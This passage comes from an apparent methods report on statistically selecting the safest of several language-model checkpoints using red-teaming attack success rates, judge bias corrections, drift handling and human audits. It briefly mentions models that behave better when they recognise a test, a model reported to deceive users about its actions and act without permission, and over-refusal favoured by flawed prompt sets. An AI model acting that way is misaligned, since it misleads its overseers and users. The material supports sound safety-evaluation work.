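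Repeated answers to one prompt also belong in one round. Kaur discusses a test from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 that sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts. Four prompts were reported to have a response more harmful than a fixed refusal, and for one of them about half of the sampled answers were disrupted. Counting all 1,640 answers as independent rounds would overstate the evidence from the test.

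Asking a judge to score the same response several times adds even less. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models judge each item in the VerifyBench benchmark ten times. The ratings had correlations between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten ratings were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

### Shuffling the prompts

Evaluators with a large pool of prompts can shuffle it so that variations of one template no longer appear in neighbouring rounds. They should use the same shuffled order for every checkpoint, to keep the benefit of shared prompts.

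Shuffling works well only if the run uses a small part of the pool. In a pool of N prompts, each prompt has m − 1 relatives, and by round r the evaluators have already used some of them. The variance of the running sum is then

1 + (m − 1)ρ(r − 1)/(N − 1)

times what it would be with independent prompts. Around round 1,090, with m = 10 and ρ = 0.3, this factor is 1.3 for a pool of 10,000 prompts and 2.6 for a pool of 1,849. When the run reaches the end of the pool, the factor is back to 3.7, whatever the order.

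Whether that matters depends on what the developer wants to know. *GYROval* cites work by Abadie and colleagues, who found that the need to allow for clustering depends on how researchers sample their data, not just on whether the data are correlated. If the pool contains every attack the developer cares about, the families are not a sample of anything larger. A shuffled run is then an ordinary random sample from the pool, and clustering adds no error.

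Most red-teaming sets use templates that are only examples of what attackers might try. Another set of templates could have favoured a different checkpoint, and shuffling can't correct for that. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.3, B would do better than A on about 13 percent of random pools of 1,849, compared with 2 percent if the prompts were independent.

### Batch means

Sometimes the rounds depend on one another but have no natural families, as when an automated attacker drifts from one idea to the next. The evaluators can cut the sequence into batches of consecutive rounds and treat each batch average as one score. Scores on either side of a boundary between batches still resemble each other, but they make up a smaller share of the batches when the batches are longer. Alexopoulos and Kim explain that, under fairly general conditions, batch averages become uncorrelated and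 normally distributed as the batches grow.

Suppose the correlation between paired differences is 0.575 for neighbouring rounds and is multiplied by 0.575 for each further round of separation. The long-run variance is then 3.7 times the variance of one round, (1 + 0.575)/(1 − 0.575), the same ratio as for the families of ten. Batches of ten capture only 83 percent of the long-run variance, and the bound on B's chance of eliminating A is about 2.3 percent. Batches of 50 capture 97 percent and lower the bound to 1.4 percent, close to the permitted 1.25 percent.

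The batch length is hard to choose because the developer doesn't know the correlations in advance. Batches that are too short make the variance estimate too low, and batches that are too long leave too few averages for a stable estimate. One algorithm that Alexopoulos and Kim describe tests whether neighbouring batch averages are still correlated. If they are, it doubles the batch length and keeps the number of batches fixed; otherwise it lets both grow in proportion to the square root of the sample size. Overlapping batches, which start at every round instead of every mth round, reduce the variance of the estimate by about a third.

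Other variance estimators need less data in theory but are riskier. Goldsman and Marshall compare batch means with several methods that provide more degrees of freedom, which lowers the constant in Rinott's procedure. Some of these methods need much longer batches before their estimates stabilize, and until then they often underestimate the variance.

Nakayama (1995), in *Selecting the best system in steady-state simulations using batch means*, proved that two-stage selection with batches is valid as δ shrinks, provided the batch length grows in proportion to 1/δ². As with rare failures, long batches are a poor fit for a fully sequential procedure. Kim and Nelson note that simulation engineers often need batches of several thousand observations. At that length, E would stay in the test long after the evaluators had enough evidence to drop it.

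### The Kim-Nelson procedures for dependent scores

Kim and Nelson's later procedures therefore separate the two tasks, using batches to estimate the variance but comparing the candidates after every score. *Ranking and Selection for Steady-State Simulation* (2002) introduced early versions for the steady state of a simulation, when the system has run long enough that its starting conditions no longer matter. Kim and Nelson (2006) gave the general theory in *On the Asymptotic Validity of Fully Sequential Selection Procedures for Steady-State Simulation*.

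The simpler procedure, KN+, collects a first stage of single scores and divides them into batches. It uses the batches to estimate the long-run variance of the difference between each pair of candidates. That estimate replaces S² in the triangle, and h² depends on the number of batches instead of n0. Screening then continues round by round as before.

KN++ starts the same way, but at set points it rebatches all the scores so far, re-estimates the long-run variance and redraws the triangle, so an underestimate from the first stage doesn't last the whole run. Malone and colleagues warn that this can require storing every past score, which is a burden in some large simulations but hardly a problem for a few thousand evaluations.

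The proof covers stationary scores, meaning their averages, variances and correlations stay the same throughout the run. An attacker that improves during the test breaks this assumption. The scores must also satisfy the central limit theorem for whole paths, and the variance estimate in KN++ must converge to the long-run variance. Under these conditions, the probability of correct selection is at least 1 − α in the limit as δ goes to zero.

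In this limit the true gaps between candidates shrink along with δ. If they stayed fixed, the sample would grow until any sensible procedure was almost certain to succeed, and we would learn little from the theorem about hard cases. Kim and Nelson consider a proof for a finite sample of dependent, non-normal scores "largely hopeless". For the checkpoints, the theorem is reassuring only if the comparison spans many families or many changes of attack strategy, so it doesn't help if all the prompts before E's elimination come from three templates.

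The original proof for KN++ also assumes that the candidates' scores are independent, which rules out shared prompts. Malone and colleagues removed this restriction by giving each rival an error allowance of α/(k − 1), as in the first Kim-Nelson procedure. This change permits shared prompts and, for five candidates, lowers the allowance per rival only from 1.27 to 1.25 percent.

In the experiments with normal scores, the lowest success rate for KN++ was 93.8 percent, against a target of 95. Those scores were independent from round to round, so the experiments tested the updating and the shared randomness but not the handling of clusters. When the evaluators know which prompts belong together, treating each family of prompts as one round is safer than relying on KN++ to account for the dependence. KN++ is more useful for a continuous stream of attacks with no clear boundaries. In that case,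 the developer should first simulate the procedure on sequences with similar correlations to see how often it picks the right candidate.

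## What happens when scores drift or the judge treats candidates unequally?

Rare failures, heavy tails and correlated prompts make a checkpoint's average score noisier than the Kim-Nelson procedure allows for, but the average still converges to the right value with enough independent prompts. If the judge is harsher on one checkpoint than on another, the average converges to a wrong value. If the attacks or the judge change during the test, there may be no single right value for the average to estimate.

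### A constant bias against the best checkpoint

Suppose A leads B by exactly δ, but the judge is too harsh on A, which lowers A's average score by b relative to B's. The running sum of their paired differences then rises by δ − b per round instead of δ. The lower limit of the triangle still starts h²S²/(2δ) below the path and rises by δ/2 per round, so the path pulls away from it at a rate of only δ/2 − b. The earlier formula for a path that falls to a line, exp(−2am/σ²), becomes

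exp(−(h²S²/(2σ²))(1 − 2b/δ)).

With b = 0, this is Paulson's bound. When b is not 0, Fabian's extra factor of one half no longer applies, because the cancellation behind it requires limits that slope at half the path's drift. At b = δ/2 the bound reaches 1, so it no longer limits the error. The true error is lower there, since the path can still leave through the top first. At b = δ the path has no drift, so by symmetry A and B are equally likely to win.

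The table shows both figures for δ = 0.02, five candidates and known variances. The last column comes from an approximate calculation for a continuously observed path.

| Bias against A | Bound on B's chance of eliminating A | B's approximate chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 1.25% |
| 0.5 points | 16% | 4.5% |
| 1 point | 100% | 13% |
| 1.5 points | none | 28% |
| 2 points | none | 50% |
| 3 points | none | 87% |

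Even half a point of bias more than triples the error, and more prompts don't help. Once the bias exceeds the true gap, more prompts make the wrong choice more likely. With a bias of three points, for example, B appears to lead by one point. If the evaluators compared averages, A would come out ahead 40 percent of the time with 100 prompts each, 13 percent with 2,100, and less than 1 percent with 10,000.

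A developer who knows the maximum bias can allow for it. If the judge's bias between any two checkpoints is at most half a point, a true lead of 2 points still averages at least 1.5 points in the scores. Running the procedure with δ = 0.015 restores the guarantee for true leads of 2 points. In the worst case, the contest between A and B then takes about 1,930 rounds on average instead of 1,090. If the maximum bias is 2 points or more, it could cancel a 2-point lead entirely, so no positive δ restores the guarantee.

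### Judges that make different errors on different checkpoints

A judge's errors are of two kinds. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that the judge marks as successful, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it marks as successful. If q is the true attack success rate, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected observed rate is

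TPR × q + FPR × (1 − q).

They give an example of two systems that both have a true attack success rate of 50 percent. The judge is right 80 percent of the time on each, yet it reports 46 percent for one and 60 percent for the other. These figures fit a true positive rate of 76 percent and a false positive rate of 16 percent on the first system, and a true positive rate of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 30 percent on the second. A developer who checked only the judge's overall accuracy would conclude that it treated the two systems equally.

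For the five checkpoints, false positives matter most, because most attacks fail. Suppose the judge catches 90 percent of successful attacks on both A and B, but wrongly flags 5 percent of A's safe responses and 2 percent of B's. The observed rates are

A: 0.9 × 0.08 + 0.05 × 0.92 = 11.8 percent

B: 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 10.8 percent.

A now appears one point worse than B, although it is really two points better. This is the three-point bias in the last row of the table, so the procedure would usually select B. If the judge had an FPR of 2 percent on both checkpoints, the order would be right, but the gap would be multiplied by TPR − FPR, or 0.88. A's observed lead would then be 1.76 points, slightly less than the guarantee requires.

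Chouldechova and colleagues collect evidence that judges' errors differ between models. In one jailbreaking study, a rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge both often mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful response, but rarely made this mistake with other models. In another study, observed success rates fell as models wrote longer responses, plausibly because the judge's errors varied with length. Other researchers have found that judge models favour their own outputs. Checkpoints of one training run probably differ less than models from different companies, but a round of safety training can easily change how a model words its refusals. A checkpoint that behaves better when it recognises a test gains a similar undeserved lead, which even a perfect judge can't remove.

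A second judge may not expose the problem. *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models uphold research-integrity norms under adversarial prompts, used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 as judges. The two agreed on 96.3 percent of the responses that both judged. On a sample of 1,000 responses, each agreed with the majority of three human labellers only about 91 percent of the time. The samples differ, but the figures suggest that the two judges share many of their errors.

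Claude Opus 4.7 also failed to return a usable verdict on 4.5 percent of responses, compared with 0.5 percent for GPT-5.5. If a judge tends to fail on the most harmful responses, dropping the missing verdicts makes whichever checkpoint produces more of those responses look safer than it is. A missing-verdict rate of 4.5 percent is more than twice the δ in the example.

Choosing prompts more cleverly can't solve the problem of a judge that treats candidates unequally. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the judge's bias can differ between candidates in unknown ways, any method that relies only on the judge's scores can be wrong at least half the time. In one possible case, A is two points safer than B, but the judge is three points too harsh on A. In another, the judge is fair and B is one point safer. The judge's scores can have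 exactly the same distribution in both cases, so any method must choose A equally often in both, and in at least one of them it is wrong at least half the time. In a simulation from an earlier version of the paper, selection by a biased judge alone never found the best candidate.

The evaluators therefore need some human verdicts. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends having people label a calibration set to estimate the judge's error rates and correct its scores. Chouldechova and colleagues add that the error rates should be reported separately for each target model. If the judge's false-positive rate were 5 percent on one checkpoint and 2 percent on the other, people would have to check about 2,700 failed attacks on each to estimate the difference with a standard error of half a percentage point.

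### One attempt or many

Two correctly measured success rates don't show which method is better if they estimate different quantities. For example, Chouldechova and colleagues examine a study that reported attack success rates of 89 percent for Generation Exploitation and 31 percent for GCG. Generation Exploitation sampled 392 responses to each prompt and kept the one that a scoring model rated most harmful, while GCG sampled only one. If a prompt has a 1 percent chance of success per attempt, at least one of 392 attempts succeeds 98 percent of the time.

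They then sampled Llama 2 chat models 49 times per prompt in each of 49 decoding settings, which control how random a model's answers are. The one-shot rate stayed near 20 percent except at the highest temperatures, where answers are most random. The share of prompts with at least one success in 49 attempts rose steadily with temperature. More randomness lowered the success rate on many vulnerable prompts, but it also gave many previously safe prompts a small chance of success, which adds up over repeated attempts. In a further test, resending each of 160 prompts 50 times at a high temperature, without a jailbreak, succeeded on 83 percent of them.

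The choice between the two measures can reverse a selection. Suppose one checkpoint always fails on 20 percent of prompts and never on the rest, while another fails 5 percent of the time on every prompt. With one attempt per prompt, the second checkpoint is safer because its failure rate is 5 percent rather than 20. With 50 attempts per prompt, the first still fails on 20 percent of prompts, but the second fails at least once on about 92 percent (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). Before the test begins, the developer therefore has to decide whether attackers who try once or attackers who try many times matter more.

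The prompts need as much scrutiny as the judge. One widely cited set of 160 "harmful" prompts includes a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found that only one of the set's ten prompts about political activities clearly violated OpenAI's policy. Selection based on such prompts would favor checkpoints that refuse ordinary questions.

### Drift that affects every checkpoint

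A bias can also change during the test. The provider of a judge model may update it, attackers learn from earlier rounds, and red-teamers switch to new prompts or tools. Ao and colleagues list drift over time among the known problems of judge models. In *LLJ Cards*, a documentation framework, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) ask evaluators to record the judge's version, settings, prompt and access date, which at least makes a change traceable.

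The Kim-Nelson procedure compares checkpoints by their paired differences, so if every checkpoint's score falls by the same amount in the same round, the change cancels. The cancellation is nearly complete even for pass-or-fail scores. For example, if an update raises the judge's false-positive rate by five points on all checkpoints, A's observed attack success rate rises by 4.6 points and B's by 4.5, because A has slightly more safe responses to misjudge.

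For this to work, the evaluators must also judge the responses round by round. If they judge all of A's responses on Monday and all of B's on Tuesday, with an update overnight, the drift becomes a constant bias between the two checkpoints.

Common drift doesn't cancel in the variance, however. Suppose the attackers improve soon after the first stage, and the attack success rates rise from 8 to 20 percent for A and from 10 to 22 percent for B. A still leads by two points, but the variance of a paired difference doubles from 0.164 to 0.332. The procedure still uses the old S², so its triangle is too small. The bound on B's chance of eliminating A rises from 1.25 to about 8 percent. KN++ would eventually correct the variance estimate, though its proof assumes the scores are stationary.

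Bandit methods that evaluate some checkpoints more often than others have a worse problem. Suppose a bandit method divides 2,000 evaluations between A and B, and the attackers improve by the same amount halfway through. In the first half, the method gives each checkpoint 500 evaluations. In the second half, it favours the apparent leader, giving A 900 and B 100.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| First half | 40 of 500 (8%) | 50 of 500 (10%) |
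| Second half | 180 of 900 (20%) | 22 of 100 (22%) |
| Both halves | 220 of 1,400 (15.7%) | 72 of 600 (12.0%) |

Model A is safer in each half but looks worse overall, because most of its evaluations came after the attacks improved. This is Simpson's paradox. Xiong, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *A/B Testing and Best-arm Identification for Linear Bandits*, warn that it can arise when an experimenter combines adaptive allocation, changing conditions and simple averages.

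The standard correction is inverse-propensity weighting, which divides each result by the probability that the method would choose that candidate at that moment. In the second half, each successful attack on B counts as 1/0.1, or ten, and each one on A as 1/0.9. The weighted rates are then 14 percent for A and 16 percent for B, which are the correct averages over the whole test. Weighting adds noise, since the variance grows with the average of 1 divided by the probability. It also can't make up for the results missing after a candidate is eliminated, because the probability of choosing that candidate is then zero.

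*Adaptive Experimentation in the Presence of Exogenous Nonstationary Variation* (2022) takes a Bayesian approach to the same problem. Its method, deconfounded Thompson sampling, tests each candidate with a probability equal to its current chance of being the best. Its statistical model also includes observed conditions, so that testing a candidate at a bad time doesn't unfairly lower its estimated performance. A red team could record the attack tool's version as such a condition, but unrecorded drift would still bias the estimates.

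### Drift that reverses the ranking

Changes that affect checkpoints differently don't cancel. Red-teamers often develop an attack against one model and then try it on others. If they use checkpoint A's responses to refine their attacks, A's score will fall faster than checkpoint B's. The Kim-Nelson proof also assumes that a checkpoint's scores don't depend on which others remain in the test, and an attacker who learns from all the survivors breaks that assumption.

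Suppose the red-teamers use one attack tool for the first 800 rounds and then replace it. The old tool succeeds 20 percent of the time against A and 10 percent against B. The new one succeeds 5 percent of the time against A and 12 percent against B. Over 3,000 rounds, 160 + 110 = 270 attacks would succeed against A and 80 + 264 = 344 against B. A is therefore the safer checkpoint by about 2.5 percentage points, which is more than δ.

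The procedure would almost certainly eliminate A before the new tool arrives. With the old tool, the variance of a paired difference is 0.25, so the triangle's limits start at 7.96 × 0.25/0.04, or about 50, and close by 0.01 per round. B gains an average of 0.10 per round, so the sum reaches the limit near round 50/0.11, or about 450. The evaluators then stop testing A, so later data cannot reveal the mistake.

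If the red-teamers had run the same attacks but used the new tool first, A would have eliminated B near round 380, reversing the choice. When both tools are available at the start, the evaluators can prevent this by mixing them at random in the intended proportions, which turns the difference between the tools into ordinary variation between prompts. They can't do this when an attacker discovers the new method only during the test.

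A single best option is also poorly defined if the best option changes from day to day, as Xiong and colleagues note. They choose the option with the highest average over a fixed period, including the times when the experimenter was testing something else. In the example, B has the better average if the period ends before about round 1,940, and A does if it ends later.

If the scores determine when a sequential procedure stops, they therefore also determine what it measures. The developer should fix the period, or preferably the mix of attacks, before testing begins. *Best of both worlds* (2026) mentions another target, the best candidate over the latest window of rounds. This suits a developer who expects attackers to abandon the old tool, but a short window contains few scores, and old attacks can return.

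### Selection methods that allow for drift

Best-arm identification under changing conditions has received less attention than research on maximizing total reward, according to *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Non-Stationary Linear Bandits* (2026). One clear result is that equal sampling, which looks wasteful in a stable environment, is the optimal strategy when the means can change arbitrarily. Xiong and colleagues bound the error of such a method, which tests one randomly chosen candidate at a time, by

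k × exp(−TΔ²/(12k)),

where T is the total number of evaluations and Δ is the best candidate's lead, averaged over the whole test. For five checkpoints, a two-point lead and a 5 percent error, T is about 690,000.

Red-teamers can do better because they can test every checkpoint in every round. If they fix the number of rounds in advance and compare the totals, the earlier rule for bounded scores, based on Hoeffding's inequality, guarantees the right choice after about 21,900 rounds (110,000 evaluations) under any pattern of drift fixed beforehand. If the averages are roughly normal, Bechhofer's procedure also works with its 10,500 evaluations, as long as its variance figure still covers the scores. Its averages estimate each checkpoint's average over the test. The extra 6,900 evaluations, which made it look inefficient next to the Kim-Nelson procedure, protect it against a reversal.

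P1, which Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues proposed in 2018, is meant to be both robust and efficient. It samples candidates by their current rank, like the rule that Zouhar and colleagues studied, and estimates their averages by inverse-propensity weighting. Xiong and colleagues describe its error rates as near-optimal in both stable and changing environments. *Best of both worlds* discusses a version that stops at a chosen confidence level, and notes that this version could never discard a candidate. That seems unavoidable if any checkpoint might improve later.

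Confidence sequences can give a range, at every round, for the average of the means so far, without assuming anything about how the mean changes. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) constructs such sequences for the average difference in score between two forecasters, which is the same kind of quantity as the paired difference between two checkpoints. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) gives large-sample versions based on the normal approximation.

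For A and B at their original rates, a sequence of this second type needs about 5,000 rounds to show that A has been safer on average, with an error allowance of 1.25 percent. Showing only that A hasn't been worse by δ or more takes about 1,250 rounds, not much more than the Kim-Nelson procedure's 1,090. But the developer gets a weaker statement, because it covers only the rounds that have already taken place. In the example with two attack tools, the sequence would correctly show B's early lead, but that doesn't help if the developer then drops A.

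When the mean is constant, evaluators can tighten a confidence sequence by taking the intersection of all its intervals so far. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) advises against this when the mean may drift, because an early interval can exclude a value that later becomes correct. A red team could track both the intersection and the original intervals, and treat an empty intersection as an alarm, since drift is the likely explanation.

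### Correcting the judge with human audits

Human audits can remove a judge's bias during the test, even when people check only a fraction of the responses. The evaluators must choose those responses at random, with probabilities they record. Let F be the judge's verdict, 1 for a successful attack and 0 for a failed one, let Y be the human verdict, and let π be the probability of an audit. The corrected score is F for a response that nobody audits and

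F + (Y − F)/π

for one that somebody does. Each correction counts 1/π times to represent similar responses that nobody checked. The average of the corrected scores is therefore right on average, however bad the judge is.

Without the weights, the audit can give the wrong failure rate. Suppose people check every response from A that the judge flags and a random tenth of the rest. With the error rates above, the judge flags 11.8 percent of A's responses. Real failures make up 7.2 percent of all responses and are flagged, while another 0.8 percent are failures the judge misses. People then check about 20.6 percent of the responses and find failures in 35 percent of those, although A's true rate is 8 percent. Counting each miss they find ten times, because they checked only a tenth of the unflagged responses, gives 7.2 + 0.8 = 8 percent. Ao and colleagues prove that the unweighted average can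 stay wrong even after infinitely many audits.

The Kim-Nelson procedure could use these corrected scores in place of the ordinary ones. For A and B, the variance of the paired difference doubles to about 0.33, so the contest takes about 2,160 rounds instead of 1,090. But people check a fifth of the responses, about 870 in total, compared with 2,170 if they judged everything. Ao and colleagues give illustrative prices of one cent for a judge's verdict and 20 cents for a person's. At those prices, the verdicts would cost about $217 instead of $434.

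The first-stage variance estimate is again the problem. Most of the extra variance comes from failures that the judge misses and an auditor catches, each of which counts as ten. About nine times in ten, the first 50 rounds contain none of these failures, and S² is then less than half the true variance, so B's chance of eliminating A rises to roughly 9 percent. As with rare failures, the procedure needs a longer first stage or a variance floor.

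PP-LUCB, Ao and colleagues' selection method, avoids estimating the variance. Like Ma and Henderson's procedure, it keeps confidence limits for every candidate. It concentrates on the leader and its closest challenger, and stops when the leader's limits no longer overlap any other candidate's. Its guarantee holds however biased the judge is, provided that every response has at least some minimum chance of an audit and the scores lie between 0 and 1. But its limits, which Ao and colleagues call conservative, allow for the largest correction that this minimum permits. That makes them too wide to use for a two-point gap. With a minimum of 10 percent, separating A from B would take tens of millions of evaluations.

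One human judgment can sometimes be used for several checkpoints. For example, an expert might list the details that would make an answer to a prompt dangerous, then grade all five responses against that list. Ao and colleagues simulated such sharing with three candidates and a 5 percent error target. It cut the average cost from 5,176 to 2,287 units when the candidates' results were correlated, and from 5,145 to 4,585 when they were independent. The error rate stayed below 5 percent. However, the method requires a short list of possible probability models that includes the true one, which red-teamers rarely have.

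*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents AAELI, the newest audit method, which is designed to use fewer human labels. AAELI estimates the average human verdict for one stream of items. It learns from past audits to predict the human verdict and sends more items to people where that verdict is hardest to predict. It then builds a confidence sequence from the corrected results by betting, like the sequences described for rare failures.

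In simulations with three judge models, AAELI needed an average of 620 human labels to narrow the interval to ten percentage points, while the best competing method needed 734. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between model answers, it needed about 870 labels instead of 1,100 to measure how often a DeepSeek model agreed with people. Its intervals kept their 95 percent coverage when the judges were all biased in the same direction, when their errors had a correlation of about 0.82, and when they all failed on the same 8 percent of items. Choosing items by how much the judges disagreed worked much worse than choosing them uniformly at random, so a red team has reason not to reserve its human reviewers for split verdicts.

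A ten-point interval is still far too wide to separate A from B. On Chatbot Arena, the narrowest interval for which Gao and colleagues report a label count is seven points wide, and it took about 1,970 labels. The number of labels grows roughly with the inverse square of the width, so a two-point interval would take about twelve times as many. Attack success rates near 10 percent would need fewer, because the verdicts vary less. AAELI also measures only one average at a time, and Gao and colleagues leave ranking several models to future work.

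Audits handle drift in the judge better than drift in the attacks. The corrected score has the right average in every round, however the judge behaves, so updating the judge changes only the noise. But if the attacks change, the human verdicts change too, and audits can't prevent an early elimination like A's. The formal guarantees cover neither kind of drift, because Gao and colleagues assume that the items, the judges' outputs and the human verdicts follow the same distribution throughout. They name drift as an open problem.

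They also assume that the human verdicts contain no errors. In *SciIntBench*, the three human annotators agreed least with each other on covert prompts, where the judge models also agreed least with people. If the reviewers are harsher on one checkpoint's style of answering, the audits will pass that bias on to the selection.

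## How would one run such a selection on real checkpoints?

Rare failures, correlated prompts and biased judges are much easier to plan for than to correct afterwards. Once the evaluators drop a checkpoint by mistake, they stop collecting the scores that might have revealed the mistake. The developer should write a complete plan before running the first prompt, while nobody knows which checkpoint a given choice would favour.

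### Writing the plan

The developer first defines what a single score measures. Chouldechova and colleagues define a threat model by the criteria for a successful attack, the distribution of attack goals and the conditions under which the attackers work. For the five checkpoints, the developer might allow attackers one attempt per goal, without access to the model's weights, and test each checkpoint with the system prompt and filters it would ship with. Before testing, the developer also has to decide how to score an empty response, a refusal that leaks half the answer and a missing verdict, because anyone who decides later will already know which checkpoint benefits.

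The evaluators should next choose δ based on the harm a difference in failure rates would cause. Suppose the developer expects attackers to make 10,000 serious attempts a month. A difference of two percentage points then means 200 more successful attacks a month, and one point means 100. If the developer would delay a release to prevent 200 successful attacks but not to prevent 100, δ should be between 0.01 and 0.02. Because a smaller δ needs many more evaluations, a δ chosen to fit the budget may be larger than the smallest difference that matters. If the judge might be biased by up to half a point, the evaluators run the procedure with a δ half a point smaller. If failures are very rare, they set the margin as a ratio of failure rates instead of a difference.

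The first stage should be long enough to include about 25 rounds in which the two closest checkpoints get different scores. The evaluators can estimate its length, n0, from the failure rates of an earlier model or a small pilot. If the scores differ on 7 percent of prompts, n0 should be about 360, and if they differ on 1 percent, about 2,500. The evaluators should discard the pilot's scores because they used those scores to design the test. A variance floor protects them if failures turn out to be rarer than expected.

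The evaluators draw attack families at random, treat each family as one round, and give every surviving checkpoint the same prompts. They fix the proportions of attack tools at the start so that a new tool can't reverse the ranking partway through.

The evaluators keep the judge's version, settings and instructions fixed for the whole run. They hide from the judge which checkpoint produced each response, and they submit all the responses from one round together. Human reviewers check a random sample of the verdicts. The evaluators record the probability of choosing each verdict for review and use the corrected scores in the selection.

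The evaluators log every prompt, response, verdict and audit probability, along with the order of the rounds, the variance estimates and the round of each elimination. Someone else can use this log to rerun and check the whole decision, and the developer can use it to plan the next selection.

Finally, the evaluators stop only when the stopping rule is met, which may be the hardest part of the plan to follow. Suppose the product team prefers checkpoint B and wants to end the test at round 600 if B is ahead. B would be ahead of A then in about 11 percent of runs, although A is safer. If the team could stop at any round it liked, the error rate would be much higher.

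The evaluators can calculate the longest possible run as soon as the first stage ends, because the variance estimates determine where every triangle closes. For the five checkpoints with independent prompts, the last triangle closes near round 6,700. A run almost never lasts that long, but if the money runs out while more than one checkpoint remains, the correct result is the list of survivors, not the current leader.

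### Sending rounds in batches

The evaluators can send 100 rounds together and screen the checkpoints after each batch, which is much faster than running one prompt at a time, since the developer's hardware can handle hundreds at once. The proof still holds because looking at the scores less often doesn't make a wrong elimination more likely. The evaluators should still calculate S² from single rounds.

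Batching requires some extra evaluations, because a checkpoint that crosses its limit early in a batch stays in until the batch ends. By then its total may have moved back inside the limit. For the five checkpoints, batches of 100 would add about 400 evaluations to the average total of 3,600, but the evaluators would wait for about 12 batches instead of about 1,090 rounds.

Using results in the order they finish can cause a bias, and Ni and colleagues warn against it because running time may be related to the result. A refusal is often much shorter than full attack instructions. If the evaluators screened whatever had arrived after ten minutes, they would see too many refusals, and a checkpoint that writes long harmful answers would look safer than it is. They should fix the batch size beforehand, wait for the whole batch and use the results in the order they sent the prompts. Hong and colleagues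 note that one lost result leaves a gap in such a sequence, so the plan needs a rule for repeating failed requests.

### Rehearsing the selection on old data

Before testing any new checkpoint, the developer can estimate the real probability of correct selection by rehearsing the procedure on old scores. Suppose the developer has stored the scores of five older checkpoints on 2,000 prompts. The rehearsals treat each checkpoint's average over those prompts as its true mean, so the developer knows which checkpoint is best. In each rehearsal, a computer draws whole prompt families at random with replacement, feeds their scores to the procedure in the planned batches, and records which checkpoint it selects. After many rehearsals, the share that selected the best checkpoint is the estimate.

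The older checkpoints probably won't be exactly δ apart, so the developer has to adjust some scores to test the hardest case. If two of them failed on 9 and 10 percent of prompts, the developer can widen the gap to two points by changing a random 1.1 percent of the second one's passes to failures.

The number of simulated selections matters too. Kim (2003), in *Comparison with a Standard via Fully Sequential Procedures*, ran 1,000 for each setting, with a target of 95 percent correct. A few settings reached only 94.4 or 94.6 percent, but when Kim repeated those settings 100,000 times, the figure was about 95.3 percent. The standard error is 0.7 points with 1,000 simulated selections and 0.2 points with 10,000, so a shortfall this small in 1,000 may be due to chance.

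Rehearsals take little effort and catch some of the worst errors. For two models that fail on 0.1 and 0.5 percent of prompts, a rehearsal with n0 = 50 would show an error rate of more than 12 percent. If people labelled the old responses, the developer can also test the effect of a biased judge by running the procedure on the judge's verdicts and comparing its choice with the checkpoint that is best according to the human labels. But a rehearsal can't include attacks that are missing from the old data. It is also a poor test for very rare failures, since a model that fails on 0.1 percent of prompts fails only about twice in 2,000.

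### When the best checkpoint isn't good enough

Even an error-free selection picks a checkpoint when all five are too dangerous to release. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, confirming that it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). If OpenAI had only asked which version of Astra was safest, it would still have selected one to release.

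Comparison with a standard adds the option of choosing none of the candidates. Kim's procedure, which extends Kim and Nelson's, treats the standard as an extra candidate, and selecting it here means releasing nothing. If no checkpoint is better than the standard, the procedure selects the standard with probability at least 1 − α. If the best checkpoint beats both the standard and every other checkpoint by at least δ, the procedure selects that checkpoint, also with probability at least 1 − α. If the best checkpoint beats the standard by less than δ, the procedure may select either the standard or a checkpoint.

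To get both guarantees, Kim adds δ/2 to the standard's score and uses a margin of δ/2 in every comparison with it. A checkpoint equal to the standard then scores δ/2 below it, and one better by δ scores δ/2 above it. The best of the six candidates is now compared with five others, so the error allowed in each comparison falls from 1.25 percent to about 1 percent.

Suppose the standard is an attack success rate of 10 percent. Showing that A's rate is lower takes about 2,070 evaluations on average, compared with 1,090 to eliminate B. The whole selection takes about 4,700 evaluations instead of 3,600.

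The standard can be a fixed number or another model. If it is a fixed number, the checkpoints shouldn't share prompts, because an easy set would make all of them look good at once. Kim explains that this gives unworthy candidates more chances to beat the standard. If the standard is the model already in service, the evaluators test it alongside the others, and shared prompts help. In one of Kim's simulations with five alternatives, a correlation of 0.75 reduced the average number of observations from 991 to 268.

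OpenAI's bar seems to have been partly of this second kind. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, that Astra had regressed from its predecessor in two areas. It deceived users more often about what it had done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. Jain also said it was not reliable enough to release safely, which sounds more like an absolute requirement.

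A developer can act on a clear regression without calculating an error probability, but this is harder when the attack success rates of two checkpoints differ by only two points. A purely relative standard also lets small regressions accumulate. If a developer accepts any model within two points of its predecessor, five releases can add ten points to the attack success rate.

### Choosing the most capable checkpoint that is safe enough

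Most developers probably want the most capable checkpoint that meets a safety limit rather than the safest one, since a model that refuses everything would be very safe but of little use. *Finding the Best in the Presence of a Stochastic Constraint* (Andradóttir, Goldsman and Kim, 2005) solves this problem in two phases. The first tests every candidate against the limit, and the second runs a version of the Kim-Nelson procedure on the capability scores of those that pass.

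No finite test can reliably classify a checkpoint that sits exactly on the limit, so the developer sets a tolerance around it. For example, the limit might be an 11 percent attack success rate, with a tolerance of one percentage point. Checkpoints at 10 percent or less should pass, those at 12 percent or more should fail, and either result is acceptable in between. For each checkpoint, the evaluators keep a running total of failures, subtracting 0.11 each round, and stop when the total leaves a triangle like the one for two candidates. If every checkpoint fails, the procedure returns "no feasible system".

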